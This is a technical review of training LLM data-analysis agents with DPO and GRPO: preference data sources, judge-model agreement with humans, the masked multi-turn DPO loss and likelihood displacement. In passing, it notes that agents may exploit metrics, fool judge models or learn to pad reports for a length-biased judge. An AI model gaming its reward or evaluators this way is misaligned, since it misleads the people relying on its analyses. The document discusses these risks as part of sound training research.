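# Fine-tuning LLM data-analysis agents on preferences with DPO and GRPO: how it is done, how stable it is and where it fails

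## Analysis agents, preference training and the claim to be tested

A data-analysis agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a data task in steps, writing code, running it and reading the output before writing more. Given a spreadsheet and a question, it may clean the data, build features (new columns for a statistical model to learn from), choose and fit that model, draw charts and write up the findings. Most of these agents run on a general-purpose LLM that developers steer only with written instructions. Some research groups now also train the underlying model for the work, using methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Both methods rely on the idea that it is often easier to compare or score finished analyses than to specify what makes one good.

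### A sales table, turn by turn

Suppose a shop manager uploads a table of orders, with columns for date, region, product, price and discount, and asks why revenue fell last quarter. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a piece of code, an interpreter executes the code, and the output is added to the text the model reads next. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao et al., 2025) describes this cycle as thought, action and observation. It ends when the agent gives an answer or reaches a preset limit on rounds. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) reports that most single-agent systems use this design, called ReAct. A run is one complete attempt, from the request to the final answer, including all the code and output in between. Papers usually call it a trajectory or a rollout.

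In the first turn of a run on the sales table, the agent might load the file and print a few rows. In the second, it notices that some orders appear twice and removes the copies. In the third, it totals the revenue and finds that it fell from €50,000 in spring (1,000 orders averaging €50) to €43,200 in summer (900 orders averaging €48). In later turns, it breaks the fall down by cause, fits a model, draws a chart and writes the report.

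Although the split is plain arithmetic, the agent still has to choose how to calculate it. If it values the 100 lost orders at the old average of €50, they account for €5,000 of the missing €6,800, and smaller orders account for the other €1,800. If it calculates the effect of the drop in order size first, that drop accounts for €2,000 and the lost orders for €4,800. Both splits add up to €6,800, and the interpreter raises no error for either.

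The agent then faces larger judgement calls. It has to decide which features to build, such as the discount rate, the number of days since a customer's last order, or a flag for school holidays. It has to choose between a simple regression that the manager can read and a more complex model that may predict better but be harder to interpret. It also has to pick a chart. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, a survey of the field by Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025), lists typical charting failures, including pie charts for trends over time, labels that run off the edge, and plots of a distribution where the question called for a comparison. Finally, the agent has to word the report. It could write "discounts caused the fall" or "the fall coincided with deeper discounts" from the same numbers, but probably only the second claim is defensible.

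The request is also vague. Rahman and colleagues discuss a very similar request, "analyze sales trends", and suggest that a good agent would first ask which period and region the user means, and whether to compare with the previous quarter, the same quarter a year earlier or a forecast. For a shop with a quiet summer every year, the choice of comparison could determine whether there is any fall to explain. The survey reports that AgentPoirot, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, recovered about 60% of the predefined insights on one benchmark when the goal was well specified, but only around 40% when it was open-ended.

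A correct final answer also does not prove that the earlier turns were sound. On another benchmark, DSEval, up to 27% of failures came from code that silently damaged the working data, for example by overwriting a table in place, even where the final output was right. In the sales example, an agent could report the correct fall in revenue but leave the manager with a corrupted table for the next question.

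### What training changes

An LLM writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The model is called a policy because it bases these probabilities on the request and everything that has happened in the run so far. Training shifts the probabilities, but it should do so only for text the model wrote. The model doesn't choose the interpreter's output, so Qiao and colleagues leave that output out of the calculation.

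The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example runs. For each token in an example, training computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, then adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these values. The examples may come from human experts or, more cheaply, from a stronger model.

Preference training instead uses preference pairs or rewards. A preference pair is two outputs for the same task, one marked better (chosen) and one marked worse (rejected). For the sales table, the chosen run might end in a line chart of monthly revenue by region and the rejected one in a pie chart of the same figures. A reward is a number for a run or a single turn, say 0.8 for the line chart and 0.3 for the pie chart. In their standard form, DPO and GRPO also keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage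 of training. It limits how far the model being trained can drift.

DPO trains the model directly on preference pairs, making the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. GRPO samples several runs of the same task, scores each one, and reinforces those that score above the group's average while discouraging those below it.

Preference data does not have to record what a person preferred. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven agents from various fields that learned from preference data. Only four have "human" among their preference criteria, and the survey includes in that category rules that people wrote as well as judgements they made. For the other seven, the preferences came from expert demonstrations, task metrics or signals from the environment, such as whether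 the agent completed the task.

Imitation through SFT is limited because the loss compares only text. For example, two plotting scripts for the sales table might differ in a single column name, so that one plots revenue and the other plots the number of units sold. The loss barely separates them because their tokens are almost identical, yet only one of the charts answers the manager's question. Conversely, a script that uses a different plotting library from the example can draw the same chart and still have a high loss.

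In *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, in which year the share of renewables in total energy had grown most. The model's code ran without error but plotted growth in the quantity of renewables instead of their share, so its answer was wrong. The researchers argue that SFT helps models write code that runs, because the training text contains correct syntax and library calls to copy. But a chart's legibility and fit to the question can be judged only once the code has run, and the SFT loss doesn't measure either.

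Multi-turn runs add a second difficulty. An example run shows the model what an expert did in situations the expert reached. When the model's own code fails in the second turn, the model may face a situation that no example covers. Du and colleagues make the related point that agents trained without interactive feedback may accumulate errors.

Execution results can also influence SFT through the choice of examples, since whoever assembles them can run the code first and keep only the runs that turned out well. Qiao and colleagues did something similar. They sampled three runs per question from a stronger model and kept a question only if all three gave the same answer. But the model still gets no feedback on its own attempts. Methods with a reward provide that feedback, and their results depend on how good it is. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (2026), a survey of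 chart models, recommends reinforcement learning where correctness depends on visual faithfulness or on the code's output, but describes it as less reliable where the reward cannot distinguish grounded reasoning from a plausible explanation. This problem could arise with a report on falling revenue.

### The survey of October 2025

Rahman and colleagues, most of them at York University in Canada, published their survey, which contains the claim that most needs testing, in October 2025. They searched for papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 587 after removing duplicates. They screened these by title and abstract, read the remaining 200 or so in full, and included 45 agents. Each agent had to use an LLM for its main reasoning, work on structured data or code, and support at least one of six stages of data science, from understanding the business problem to monitoring a deployed model. It also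 had to plan over several steps with tools, or at least use structured prompts to generate and execute analyses.

In the column that records how each agent learns, 40 of the 45 agents are labelled "Prompt-only", two of them with an addition such as unit tests. Only three entries name any training of the model itself: TableLLM (fine-tuned), DAAgent (instruction-tuned, a form of SFT) and Toolformer (self-supervised). No entry mentions DPO or GRPO.

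According to the paper's outlook, DPO, GRPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) all "remain unstable and underexplored for end to end workflows". RLHF is an older approach in which a separate model learns to predict people's preferences and then supplies the reward. The same outlook recommends DPO and GRPO a few sentences later as lightweight ways to bring chart quality, model selection and feature engineering closer to human judgement.

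The survey's own table supports "underexplored" but not "unstable". The sentence making the claim cites general papers on the three methods and no experiment on analysis agents. The survey's sample could hardly have supplied one, since agents that nobody has trained can't show whether training is unstable. Elsewhere, the survey gives sensible reasons to expect trouble: rewards are sparse, attempts cost money when they involve running code or calling an outside service, and goals such as interpretability or the quality of an insight are hard to express as a formula, which leads agents to exploit whatever metric is used instead. There is also direct evidence, since Qiao and colleagues saw runs degenerate while training their agent, DataMind. But that finding covers one system and one training recipe, based on a relative of GRPO, and is not evidence about DPO.

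The recommendation is also a hypothesis, since the survey cites no case in which either method brought an analysis agent closer to human judgement. The survey describes GRPO as an extension of DPO to rankings of whole groups, which obscures a practical difference. GRPO needs a score for every run, and that score can come from a unit test or a known correct answer as easily as from someone's preference. Five of the survey's eight authors have since tried GRPO on charts, in the January 2026 paper with the renewables example.

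The survey also states that current data-science agents "do not yet employ preference-based alignment" and that DPO and GRPO remain unexplored for their workflows. Seven months earlier, in March 2025, Ko, Park and colleagues (2025) had used DPO in *FeRG-LLM* to train a model that proposes features for tabular data. It is debatable whether FeRG-LLM is an agent, because its dialogue has two turns, ideas first and code second, and the model does not read what its code produced. But the survey's own criteria are looser than that, and its 45 systems include CAAFE, a prompt-based feature-engineering tool that Ko and colleagues compare with FeRG-LLM. If CAAFE belongs on the list, FeRG-LLM does too, and the survey's statement was wrong about DPO when it appeared.

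The survey missed the work on GRPO mostly because of timing. DataMind, an analysis agent by any definition, was trained with a close variant of GRPO, but it came out in September 2025, probably too late for a survey of that size to include. *DeepAnalyze* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent with GRPO itself, but it is dated 19 October, about two weeks after the survey, so leaving it out was not an oversight. The survey's statement about GRPO is nevertheless now out of date.

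A narrower version of the statement is better supported. FeRG-LLM learned from pairs ranked by a predictive-accuracy score, DataMind from agreement with reference answers, and DeepAnalyze from fixed rules and another language model's judgements. None of the three learned from people comparing finished analyses, so they do not show that this kind of training brings an agent's work closer to what people want. A stable training run can raise a score that managers don't care about, and a run that is producing charts people like better can still become unstable. We therefore need to ask separately whether DPO or GRPO training stays stable when an agent works over many turns, and whether people judge the resulting charts, features, models and reports to be better.

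## Turning human judgement into a training signal

DPO needs comparisons between outputs, and GRPO needs scores. Either can come from people, a judge model (a language or vision-language model that scores outputs in place of a person), a performance metric or a reference answer. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys how developers build this data and argues that what a model learns depends on the training algorithm and also on which candidate outputs developers generate, who or what evaluates them, and how those evaluations become training examples.

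Pairs ranked by a metric or a judge model, such as those in FeRG-LLM, contain no human preference, although researchers tend to call them "preference data" too. DPO works with these pairs, but it trains the model to satisfy the metric or the judge.

### What each source costs and misses

Asking people is the most direct method, and for single charts it is fairly cheap. For *VisJudge-Bench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 3,090 charts and dashboards from 603 crowd workers, paid about $10 an hour. The workers answered six questions per image, about qualities such as accuracy, readability and colour, and took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 15 images. With three workers per image, the ratings cost $1–2 per image, excluding platform fees and the time of the three experts who reviewed every image. Rating an agent's complete run would cost much more, because the reviewer has to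 read code and check what happened to the data.

Raters who see a chart without its data also miss many errors. Xie and colleagues took their images from the web, mostly without the underlying data, so their question about accuracy covers only visible faults such as a truncated axis. Their raters could not have told whether an agent had plotted units sold under the heading "revenue". Human ratings therefore suit qualities that a person can assess from the output alone, such as legibility, emphasis, wording and fit to the question.

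Judge models are suited to the same outputs and can score far more of them. GRPO generates new runs throughout training and needs them scored before each update, which is too fast for human reviewers. Each score takes one or more model calls. A judge that receives only the finished chart can miss the same errors as the crowd workers, but developers can also give it the code and the table. Judges also have their own biases. Song lists a tendency to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and text from the judge's own model family.

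A metric can rank predictive models. A common one is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which applies when a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a customer will order again. In this example, AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly picked returning customer a higher score than a randomly picked lost one. Suppose two returning customers score 0.8 and 0.4, and two lost customers score 0.5 and 0.2. The returning customer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

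Computing AUC takes only processor time and held-out data with known outcomes, so it suits feature engineering and model choice where prediction is the goal. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are realistic or whether the manager can understand the model. It can also reward a useless feature. A column counting the loyalty points customers earned on their repeat order would raise the AUC, but the shop would not have that data yet when it needed the prediction.

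Reference answers suit questions with one correct result, such as total summer revenue. Somebody has to write and check each answer, but comparing outputs with it then takes little work. The method fails when several answers are defensible. In the sales example, if the reference attributes €5,000 of the fall to lost orders, the equally valid €4,800 would be marked wrong. With charts, the reference may even be worse than the output. *Drawing Pandas* (2024), a benchmark for plotting code, describes the generated plots as often better than the reference plots and favours scoring against the task description. Ready-made answers are probably also scarce for open-ended work, because *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Pacchiardi and Hernandez-Orallo, 2025) found that existing evaluations concentrate on goal-oriented tasks and largely ignore data management and exploration.

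### How well judge models agree with people

Most studies report agreement as a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. *MatPlotAgent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4V to score charts in the MatPlotBench benchmark from 0 to 100 against a reference figure. *VegaChat* (2026) tested the same scoring method on charts from two other datasets. *Drawing Pandas* used GPT-4o to score each plot twice, once against the task description and once against the reference plot. Xie and colleagues gave their judges no reference. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on short reports, each made up of one chart and a written insight.

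| Study | What people assessed | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Charts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for 100 tasks | GPT-4V with reference figure | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| *VegaChat* | 171 charts, three ratings each | MatPlotBench scoring | 0.73 |
| *Drawing Pandas* | All plots from the best system, one rater | GPT-4o with task description | 0.85 |
| *Drawing Pandas* | The same plots | GPT-4o with reference plot | 0.66 |
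| Xie and colleagues | 648 charts and dashboards, three ratings each plus expert review | GPT-5 | 0.43 |
| Xie and colleagues | The same images | GPT-4o | 0.48 |
| Xie and colleagues | The same images | A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on human ratings | 0.69 |
| Gan and colleagues | Five reports on each of two datasets, four annotators | GPT-4o, strictest prompt | 0.55 and 0.65 (Kendall's tau) |

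Judges seem to do better when they have something definite to check. The 0.85 from *Drawing Pandas* is for following instructions, and the only human rater was the paper's first author, who scored the same thing as the judge. General chart quality is harder to judge. Xie and colleagues' judges did worst on composition and colour, where even the better untuned models had correlations below 0.4.

A newer model can be a worse judge in some respects. GPT-5's scores were closer to people's than GPT-4o's on average (0.55 points away on a five-point scale, against 0.61), but they matched people's ranking of the charts less well. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so a current model may do better, but a team would have to check that on its own charts. It should also test the exact judge it plans to use. Gan and colleagues, for example, validated their prompt with GPT-4o, then used the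 much smaller GPT-4.1-nano as the judge in their larger experiments.

*Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges of chart captions and answers to questions about charts. It reports about 80% agreement for small, open judges, but this is agreement with two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, not with people. To check the two larger models, two of the researchers rated 100 responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81. The paper describes this as a high correlation but gives no coefficient, and an average gap of nearly a full point is large on a five-point scale.

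The small judge that agreed most closely with the larger models, LLaVA-Critic-7B, also had the strongest bias towards longer answers. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its choice in roughly 40% of cases. An agent trained on such a judge's choices could learn to write longer reports instead of better ones.

Training a judge on human ratings improves it a lot. Xie and colleagues used GRPO to tune Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, on 2,163 of their rated images, rewarding it for predicting people's scores. This raised its correlation with human ratings from 0.34 to 0.69. They then had other models revise draft charts using comments from different judges. Chart scores fell by 2.4 points on average with comments from the untuned 7B model and rose by 6.1 with comments from the tuned one. The comments were used to revise charts, not to train models, but the result suggests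 that feedback from a poor judge can be worse than no feedback.

### Why a high correlation can hide bad rankings

DPO and GRPO compare outputs for the same task, often from the same model, so many of the charts they compare are similar. A correlation calculated over a mixed collection of charts can provide very little information about these comparisons.

Suppose a fifth of the charts are failures, such as blank plots, and both people and the judge give them 10 out of 100. Both score the rest between 70 and 90, but the judge's scores within that range are random. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's is still about 0.97. This judge would reliably teach an agent to avoid blank plots, but its choice between two decent line charts would be random.

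Xie and colleagues' results probably contain a milder version of this. Their tuned judge's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings over the whole test set, but only 0.58 on single charts, 0.57 on figures with several charts and 0.38 on dashboards. People rated dashboards higher on average (3.56 out of 5, against 2.91 for single charts), so part of the overall correlation could come just from the judge recognising dashboards and scoring them higher. GPT-5's scores for dashboard accuracy had a correlation of about zero with people's.

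Yang and colleagues correlated the average scores of 100 random batches of 25 charts instead of the scores of single charts. That alone shouldn't inflate the result, because averaging random batches from one pool shrinks the shared variation and the noise in equal proportion. But the figures still need some care, because the pool probably included plenty of obvious failures. GPT-4's charts averaged only 49 out of 100 on this benchmark. By contrast, if a study correlates the average scores of ten systems, most of the judge's mistakes on single charts cancel out, and the correlation can be close to 1 even if the judge often ranks similar charts wrongly.

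Gan and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is easier to relate to training pairs. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.55 to 0.65 means that the judge and a person agreed on about eight pairs in ten, compared with five by chance. But the researchers picked the five reports for each test from the top, the bottom and three evenly spaced points of the judge's own ranking of about 1,500, so they were easier to tell apart than typical training pairs. The annotators could barely distinguish between top-scoring reports from different settings when they compared them later.

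A better test before training is for the team to sample pairs of outputs from its own agent, with both outputs answering the same request, and have at least two people compare them. The judge's rate of agreement with people is then informative, especially when compared with how often the people agree with each other.

### When experts disagree

That second share may be low. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same football data and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had chosen different statistical models and control variables, and many of those choices were reasonable.

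Gan and colleagues' four annotators also disagreed with one another, although all had extensive experience in data science and visualisation. The researchers measured their agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, and got values between 0.51 and 0.65. For four raters, that means an average rank correlation of only about 0.35 to 0.53 between pairs of annotators. The best judge's average rank correlation with the annotators was 0.60 on one dataset and 0.72 on the other, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another. However, the researchers had picked it as the best of three judges using this same small test.

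Crowd ratings are noisy. In Xie and colleagues' study, a single worker's rating differed from the workers' average by 0.64 to 0.70 points, nearly as much as the charts varied in quality (a standard deviation of 0.72). If two charts are truly half a point apart and a different worker rates each one, errors of this size would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed. Averaging three workers per chart reduces that to a little over a fifth. Asking one person to compare both charts directly would probably help more, because someone who rates generously would do so for both charts.

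A pair label doesn't show whether analysts disagreed. If three analysts prefer the simple regression and one prefers the complex model, the dataset records "simple regression: chosen", just as it would if all four had agreed. If only one analyst labels each pair, the model may partly learn individual analysts' preferences.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and Xie and colleagues screened for it with test questions whose answers were obvious. They also removed or corrected outlying scores, which affected a little over a quarter of the images. That makes sense when an annotator gives everything the same score, but it may also delete a sincere minority view. For analysis work, it would often be better to tell annotators who the output is for, because "Which chart would you show the shop manager?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Which chart is better?"

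### Choosing what to label

A label for a whole run is the simplest to collect, and it covers things that only show at the end, such as whether the report answers the question. But if the agent in the sales example removes duplicates correctly, then overwrites a column, then draws a good chart, all three turns get the same label.

Song finds labels for individual steps most effective where the intermediate steps are explicit, as in mathematics and coding. Some methods produce these labels without human annotators. One restarts the model several times from an intermediate point and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Another uses binary search to look for the first mistake, which takes about four tests in a 16-turn run. Both methods need a known correct answer, and the search also assumes that a run stays wrong after its first mistake. Analysis agents can break that assumption because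 they often notice an odd result and go back to fix it. A sensible compromise might be to have people label whole runs and automatically check turns where a fault is easy to define, such as an unexpected change in the number of rows.

Labellers can give each output one overall score or separate scores for qualities such as accuracy, readability and relevance. Separate scores take longer but are more useful. If one chart gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for looks, and another gets the reverse, their averages are equal, although a manager should clearly receive the accurate one. With separate scores, developers can require accuracy instead of averaging it with other qualities, and they can change the weights later without collecting new labels. *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific visualisation agents, has its judge score each expert-written criterion separately from 0 to 10. It shuffles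 the criteria between trials because their order can affect the scores.

Separate scores also reveal conflicts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of general text. They therefore select pairs before DPO. When a pair has been labelled for one quality, such as readability, small reward models estimate how far the chosen output leads or trails on each of the other qualities, on a scale from −1 to 1. They add up these gaps and reverse the sign, so a low score means that the chosen output is also better overall on the other qualities. If the chosen chart leads by 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on relevance, the pair scores −1.0 and is a good candidate to keep. If it trails by 0.8 on accuracy and leads by 0.1 on relevance, the pair scores +0.7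 and is probably dropped.

Training on the best 30% of pairs beat training on all of them, but the tests covered only general chat. The method also treats most conflicts as faults in the data. In data analysis, some conflicts are real trade-offs, such as when one model predicts better than another but is harder to explain. A filter that discards these conflicts could remove the decisions where the agent needs guidance.

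Ties also need a rule. Standard DPO cannot represent a tie, so forcing labellers to choose when they see no difference puts random labels into the training data. It is safer to let them answer "no difference" and leave those pairs out. GRPO handles ties more easily because it treats runs with equal scores the same, but it learns little from a judge that gives nearly everything a 4. Xie and colleagues saw this bunching of scores in several models. A judge that scores generously but still separates the outputs does less harm, because both methods depend on differences between outputs.

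When votes on a pair are split, developers can drop the pair or give it a graded label. Song describes one method that trains towards a soft target, so that a narrow preference counts for less than a clear one. If a model is the judge, developers can show it each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and keep only the pairs where the verdict stays the same.

Discarding every close call leaves pairs with reliable labels, but many will compare a good chart with an obviously broken one, which the agent may already be able to tell apart. Song describes methods that look for uncertain pairs instead, and these pairs seem the best use of a limited budget for human labels. Candidate outputs from a stronger model are easy to reuse but may show mistakes and successes that the agent would never produce. The agent's own outputs avoid that problem, but developers have to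 keep generating and labelling new ones as the agent changes.

### Public data

VisJudge-Bench is public and probably the most useful of these releases, but it scores images separately, not in pairs. Its charts show different data and come without their code, so pairing them would not teach an agent which of two charts to draw for the same request. It is better suited to training or testing a judge. Laskar and colleagues released about 100,000 verdicts on text about charts, all from the two large models. They also wrote one good and one bad response for each of 400 charts, but the two differ in whether they follow formatting and length instructions. Gan and colleagues published their generated reports, but their main human comparison covered only 60 pairs. UltraFeedback is large but covers general text.

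None of these datasets records people's choices between complete runs by analysis agents. One may exist elsewhere, but a team that wants such data will probably have to collect it. If a data scientist paid $60 an hour needs 30 minutes to compare two runs, getting three opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $90,000.

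## Training on pairs of runs with DPO

Once a team has its pairs, it can train on them with DPO without any further need for an interpreter, a judge model or a human reviewer. This makes DPO simpler and cheaper to run than methods that score new runs throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 for chat, where an output is usually a single reply. An analysis agent's run has many turns and includes output from an interpreter, so developers have to adapt the loss.

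### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the same goal as RLHF. The policy, written π, should earn a high reward r(x, y) for its output y on task x, but it should stay close to the reference model, π₀. Training therefore aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between π and π₀. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the cost of moving. The policy that maximises this has a simple form:

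π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

It takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities for task x add up to 1. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output, but DPO gets round this. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

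The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that a chosen output y⁺ beats a rejected output y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. Both outputs belong to the same task, so the Z(x) terms cancel in the subtraction. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

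loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Each of the two β log terms is an implicit reward, the score that the policy assigns to an output. When training starts, π and π₀ are identical, so both terms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, the policy gives a recorded preference a probability of 90% once the gap between the two log-ratios reaches about 22. That is a very large change in relative probability, but a run contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a small change in each token's probability is enough.

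### Leaving out the interpreter's text

For a run, let sₜ be everything before turn t, aₜ the text the model writes in that turn, and oₜ the output that comes back. The probability of the run is the product over all turns of π(aₜ|sₜ), which belongs to the model, and P(oₜ|sₜ, aₜ), which belongs to the interpreter. The reference model would face the same interpreter, so P cancels in the ratio between the two. This leaves:

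log [π(run) / π₀(run)] = Σₜ ( log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log π₀(aₜ|sₜ) )

Each log π(aₜ|sₜ) is in turn a sum over the tokens the model wrote in that turn.

The interpreter's probabilities cancel, but an LLM also assigns a probability to every token of an error message or a printed table, and these probabilities generally differ between π and π₀. If a training script sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the run, these differences enter the loss. Developers therefore mask the tool output by keeping it in the model's input but excluding its tokens from the sum.

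*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared masked and unmasked training on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems with a Python interpreter in up to six turns. Masked DPO scored higher on all four, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on MATH, a harder set. The researchers observed that bad code can trigger long, strange messages, and argue that learning to predict these damages the model's reasoning. Analysis agents print tables as well as error messages, so masking probably matters at least as much for them.

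Xiong, Shi and colleagues show that the derivation of the masked loss is exact only when the code determines the output, although the cancellation seems to justify the loss for any tool. They find the best policy by working backwards from the final turn, which leaves an extra term for each output the model receives. This term is the value of the situation the run reached minus the average value of the situations the same code could have led to, so it measures luck. A deterministic interpreter can return only one output, so the term is zero. When the output can vary, the loss attributes the effect of luck to the model.

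Suppose the agent splits the shop's customers at random into a training set and a test set, fits a regression and gets an AUC of 0.78. Another run uses identical code but gets 0.74 because its random split is different. If the run with the higher AUC is preferred, DPO can only reinforce differences in what the model wrote afterwards, including the sentence that reports the higher number.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term with a second network, but this gives up much of DPO's simplicity. With an analysis agent, it is often easier to remove the randomness by fixing the random seeds and working from a frozen copy of the database. The loss formula printed in their paper has the chosen and rejected runs the wrong way round, so anyone who copies it should check its sign.

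### Sampling, pairing and training again

Training normally starts with SFT, because a model that never succeeds produces no runs worth choosing. Developers then sample several runs per task, pair a better run with a worse one, train on the pairs, and repeat with the new model.

After SFT, Xiong, Shi and colleagues did three rounds of this, with about 20,000 questions in each. They sampled 30 runs per question, 20 from the current model and ten from the previous round's model, and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They threw out runs in which the model gave the correct answer even though its code had just failed, because it had probably memorised the answer. They then drew one correct and one incorrect run at random from the remaining runs. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round, and they trained on each set for at most one pass.

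They then changed one setting at a time. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open model from Google:

| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Full method, β = 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Tool output unmasked | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| Reference model fixed after SFT | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| β = 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| β = 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Six samples per question | 82.0 | 49.2 |
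| All samples from the current model | 83.1 | 49.5 |
| Extra SFT term in the loss | 81.7 | 49.5 |

Differences of about a point could be chance, especially on GSM8K, which has only 1,319 test questions. The choice of reference model had the largest effect. The full method replaces the reference model with the latest policy after every round, so the policy can move further from its starting point. The researchers suspect this worked because checking a final answer gives a fairly reliable reward. If the reward comes from a judge model that an agent can fool, a fixed reference model may be safer.

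The lowest β gave the biggest gain in the first round, but the model's runs then became too similar to provide useful pairs for later rounds.

The training made the models more reliable, but it does not seem to have taught them to solve new kinds of problem. With more than 16 attempts per question, the tuned models solved about as many questions as the SFT models did. An analysis agent that never checks for a seasonal pattern would probably not learn to do so from DPO on its own runs, and would need examples of such checks first.

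### Whole runs or single steps

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, took the most direct approach by pairing an expert's run with the agent's own failed run at the same task. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), raised the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 on a simulated shopping site, and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar variations of simulated science experiments.

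When DPO compares whole runs, the loss pushes down the probability of every turn in the rejected run, including the good ones. The only exception is a turn that the chosen run also contains, word for word and at the same point, because the two contributions then cancel.

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song et al., 2024) introduces IPR, a method that tries to locate the agent's mistake within a run. IPR follows an expert's run up to some turn and then lets the agent take over. It scores each step by restarting the SFT agent from that step five times and averaging the final rewards. If the agent's step scores clearly below the expert's, and the agent's run also ends with a lower reward, IPR creates a pair from the two continuations. Both share everything before that turn, so DPO on the continuations neither rewards nor penalizes the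 earlier steps. The full loss adds DPO on whole runs, DPO on these continuations and an SFT term on the expert runs.

One of their three test tasks, InterCodeSQL, is close to data analysis. An agent queries a database over up to ten turns and sees the result of each query. The average reward was 54.9 after SFT, 57.2 with ETO and 61.3 with IPR. This is encouraging, but the test had only 200 tasks, and the researchers reported the best training round for both ETO and IPR. The SFT term could also account for some of the gap.

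Step-level pairs need a lot of computation. For a ten-turn expert run, estimating how good the expert's step and the agent's step are at every turn takes up to about 100 partial runs. With an analysis agent, each partial run must also start with the right tables and variables in memory, so the system must save the interpreter's state or rerun the earlier code. Rerunning may be fine for short queries, but it takes a lot of computation if an early turn fits a large model.

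Direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO) keeps whole-run pairs but gives later turns less weight. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, and also adjusts for the length of the run. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a ten-turn run, the first turn has a weight of 1, the fifth 0.47 and the tenth 0.06. This could suit mistakes in data cleaning, which tend to come early and affect everything after them. But an analysis agent usually draws its chart and writes its report in the last turns, which would get very little weight.

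*SDPO* (2025), a later method that trains social agents on segments of a conversation, argues that DMPO applies the Bradley–Terry model incorrectly and adjusts for length without justifying the adjustment or explaining its effect. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) still applied DMPO to command-line agents, pairing higher-scoring and lower-scoring runs from automatically generated tasks. It describes standard DPO as mathematically suboptimal over several turns because the method ignores changes in the environment. That seems too strong for a deterministic interpreter, since Xiong, Shi and colleagues derived the plain masked sum for that case.

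### When the chosen run becomes less likely

DPO training can make the chosen run less likely even as the loss falls, which is called likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen run has changed relative to that of the rejected run. Suppose β is 0.1, and during training the log-probability of the chosen run falls by 5 while that of the rejected run falls by 25. The difference is 20, which β scales down to 2, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. This looks like success on the training dashboard, but the chosen run is now about 148 times less likely than before (e⁵ ≈ 148), and the lost probability has gone to other runs that nobody labelled.

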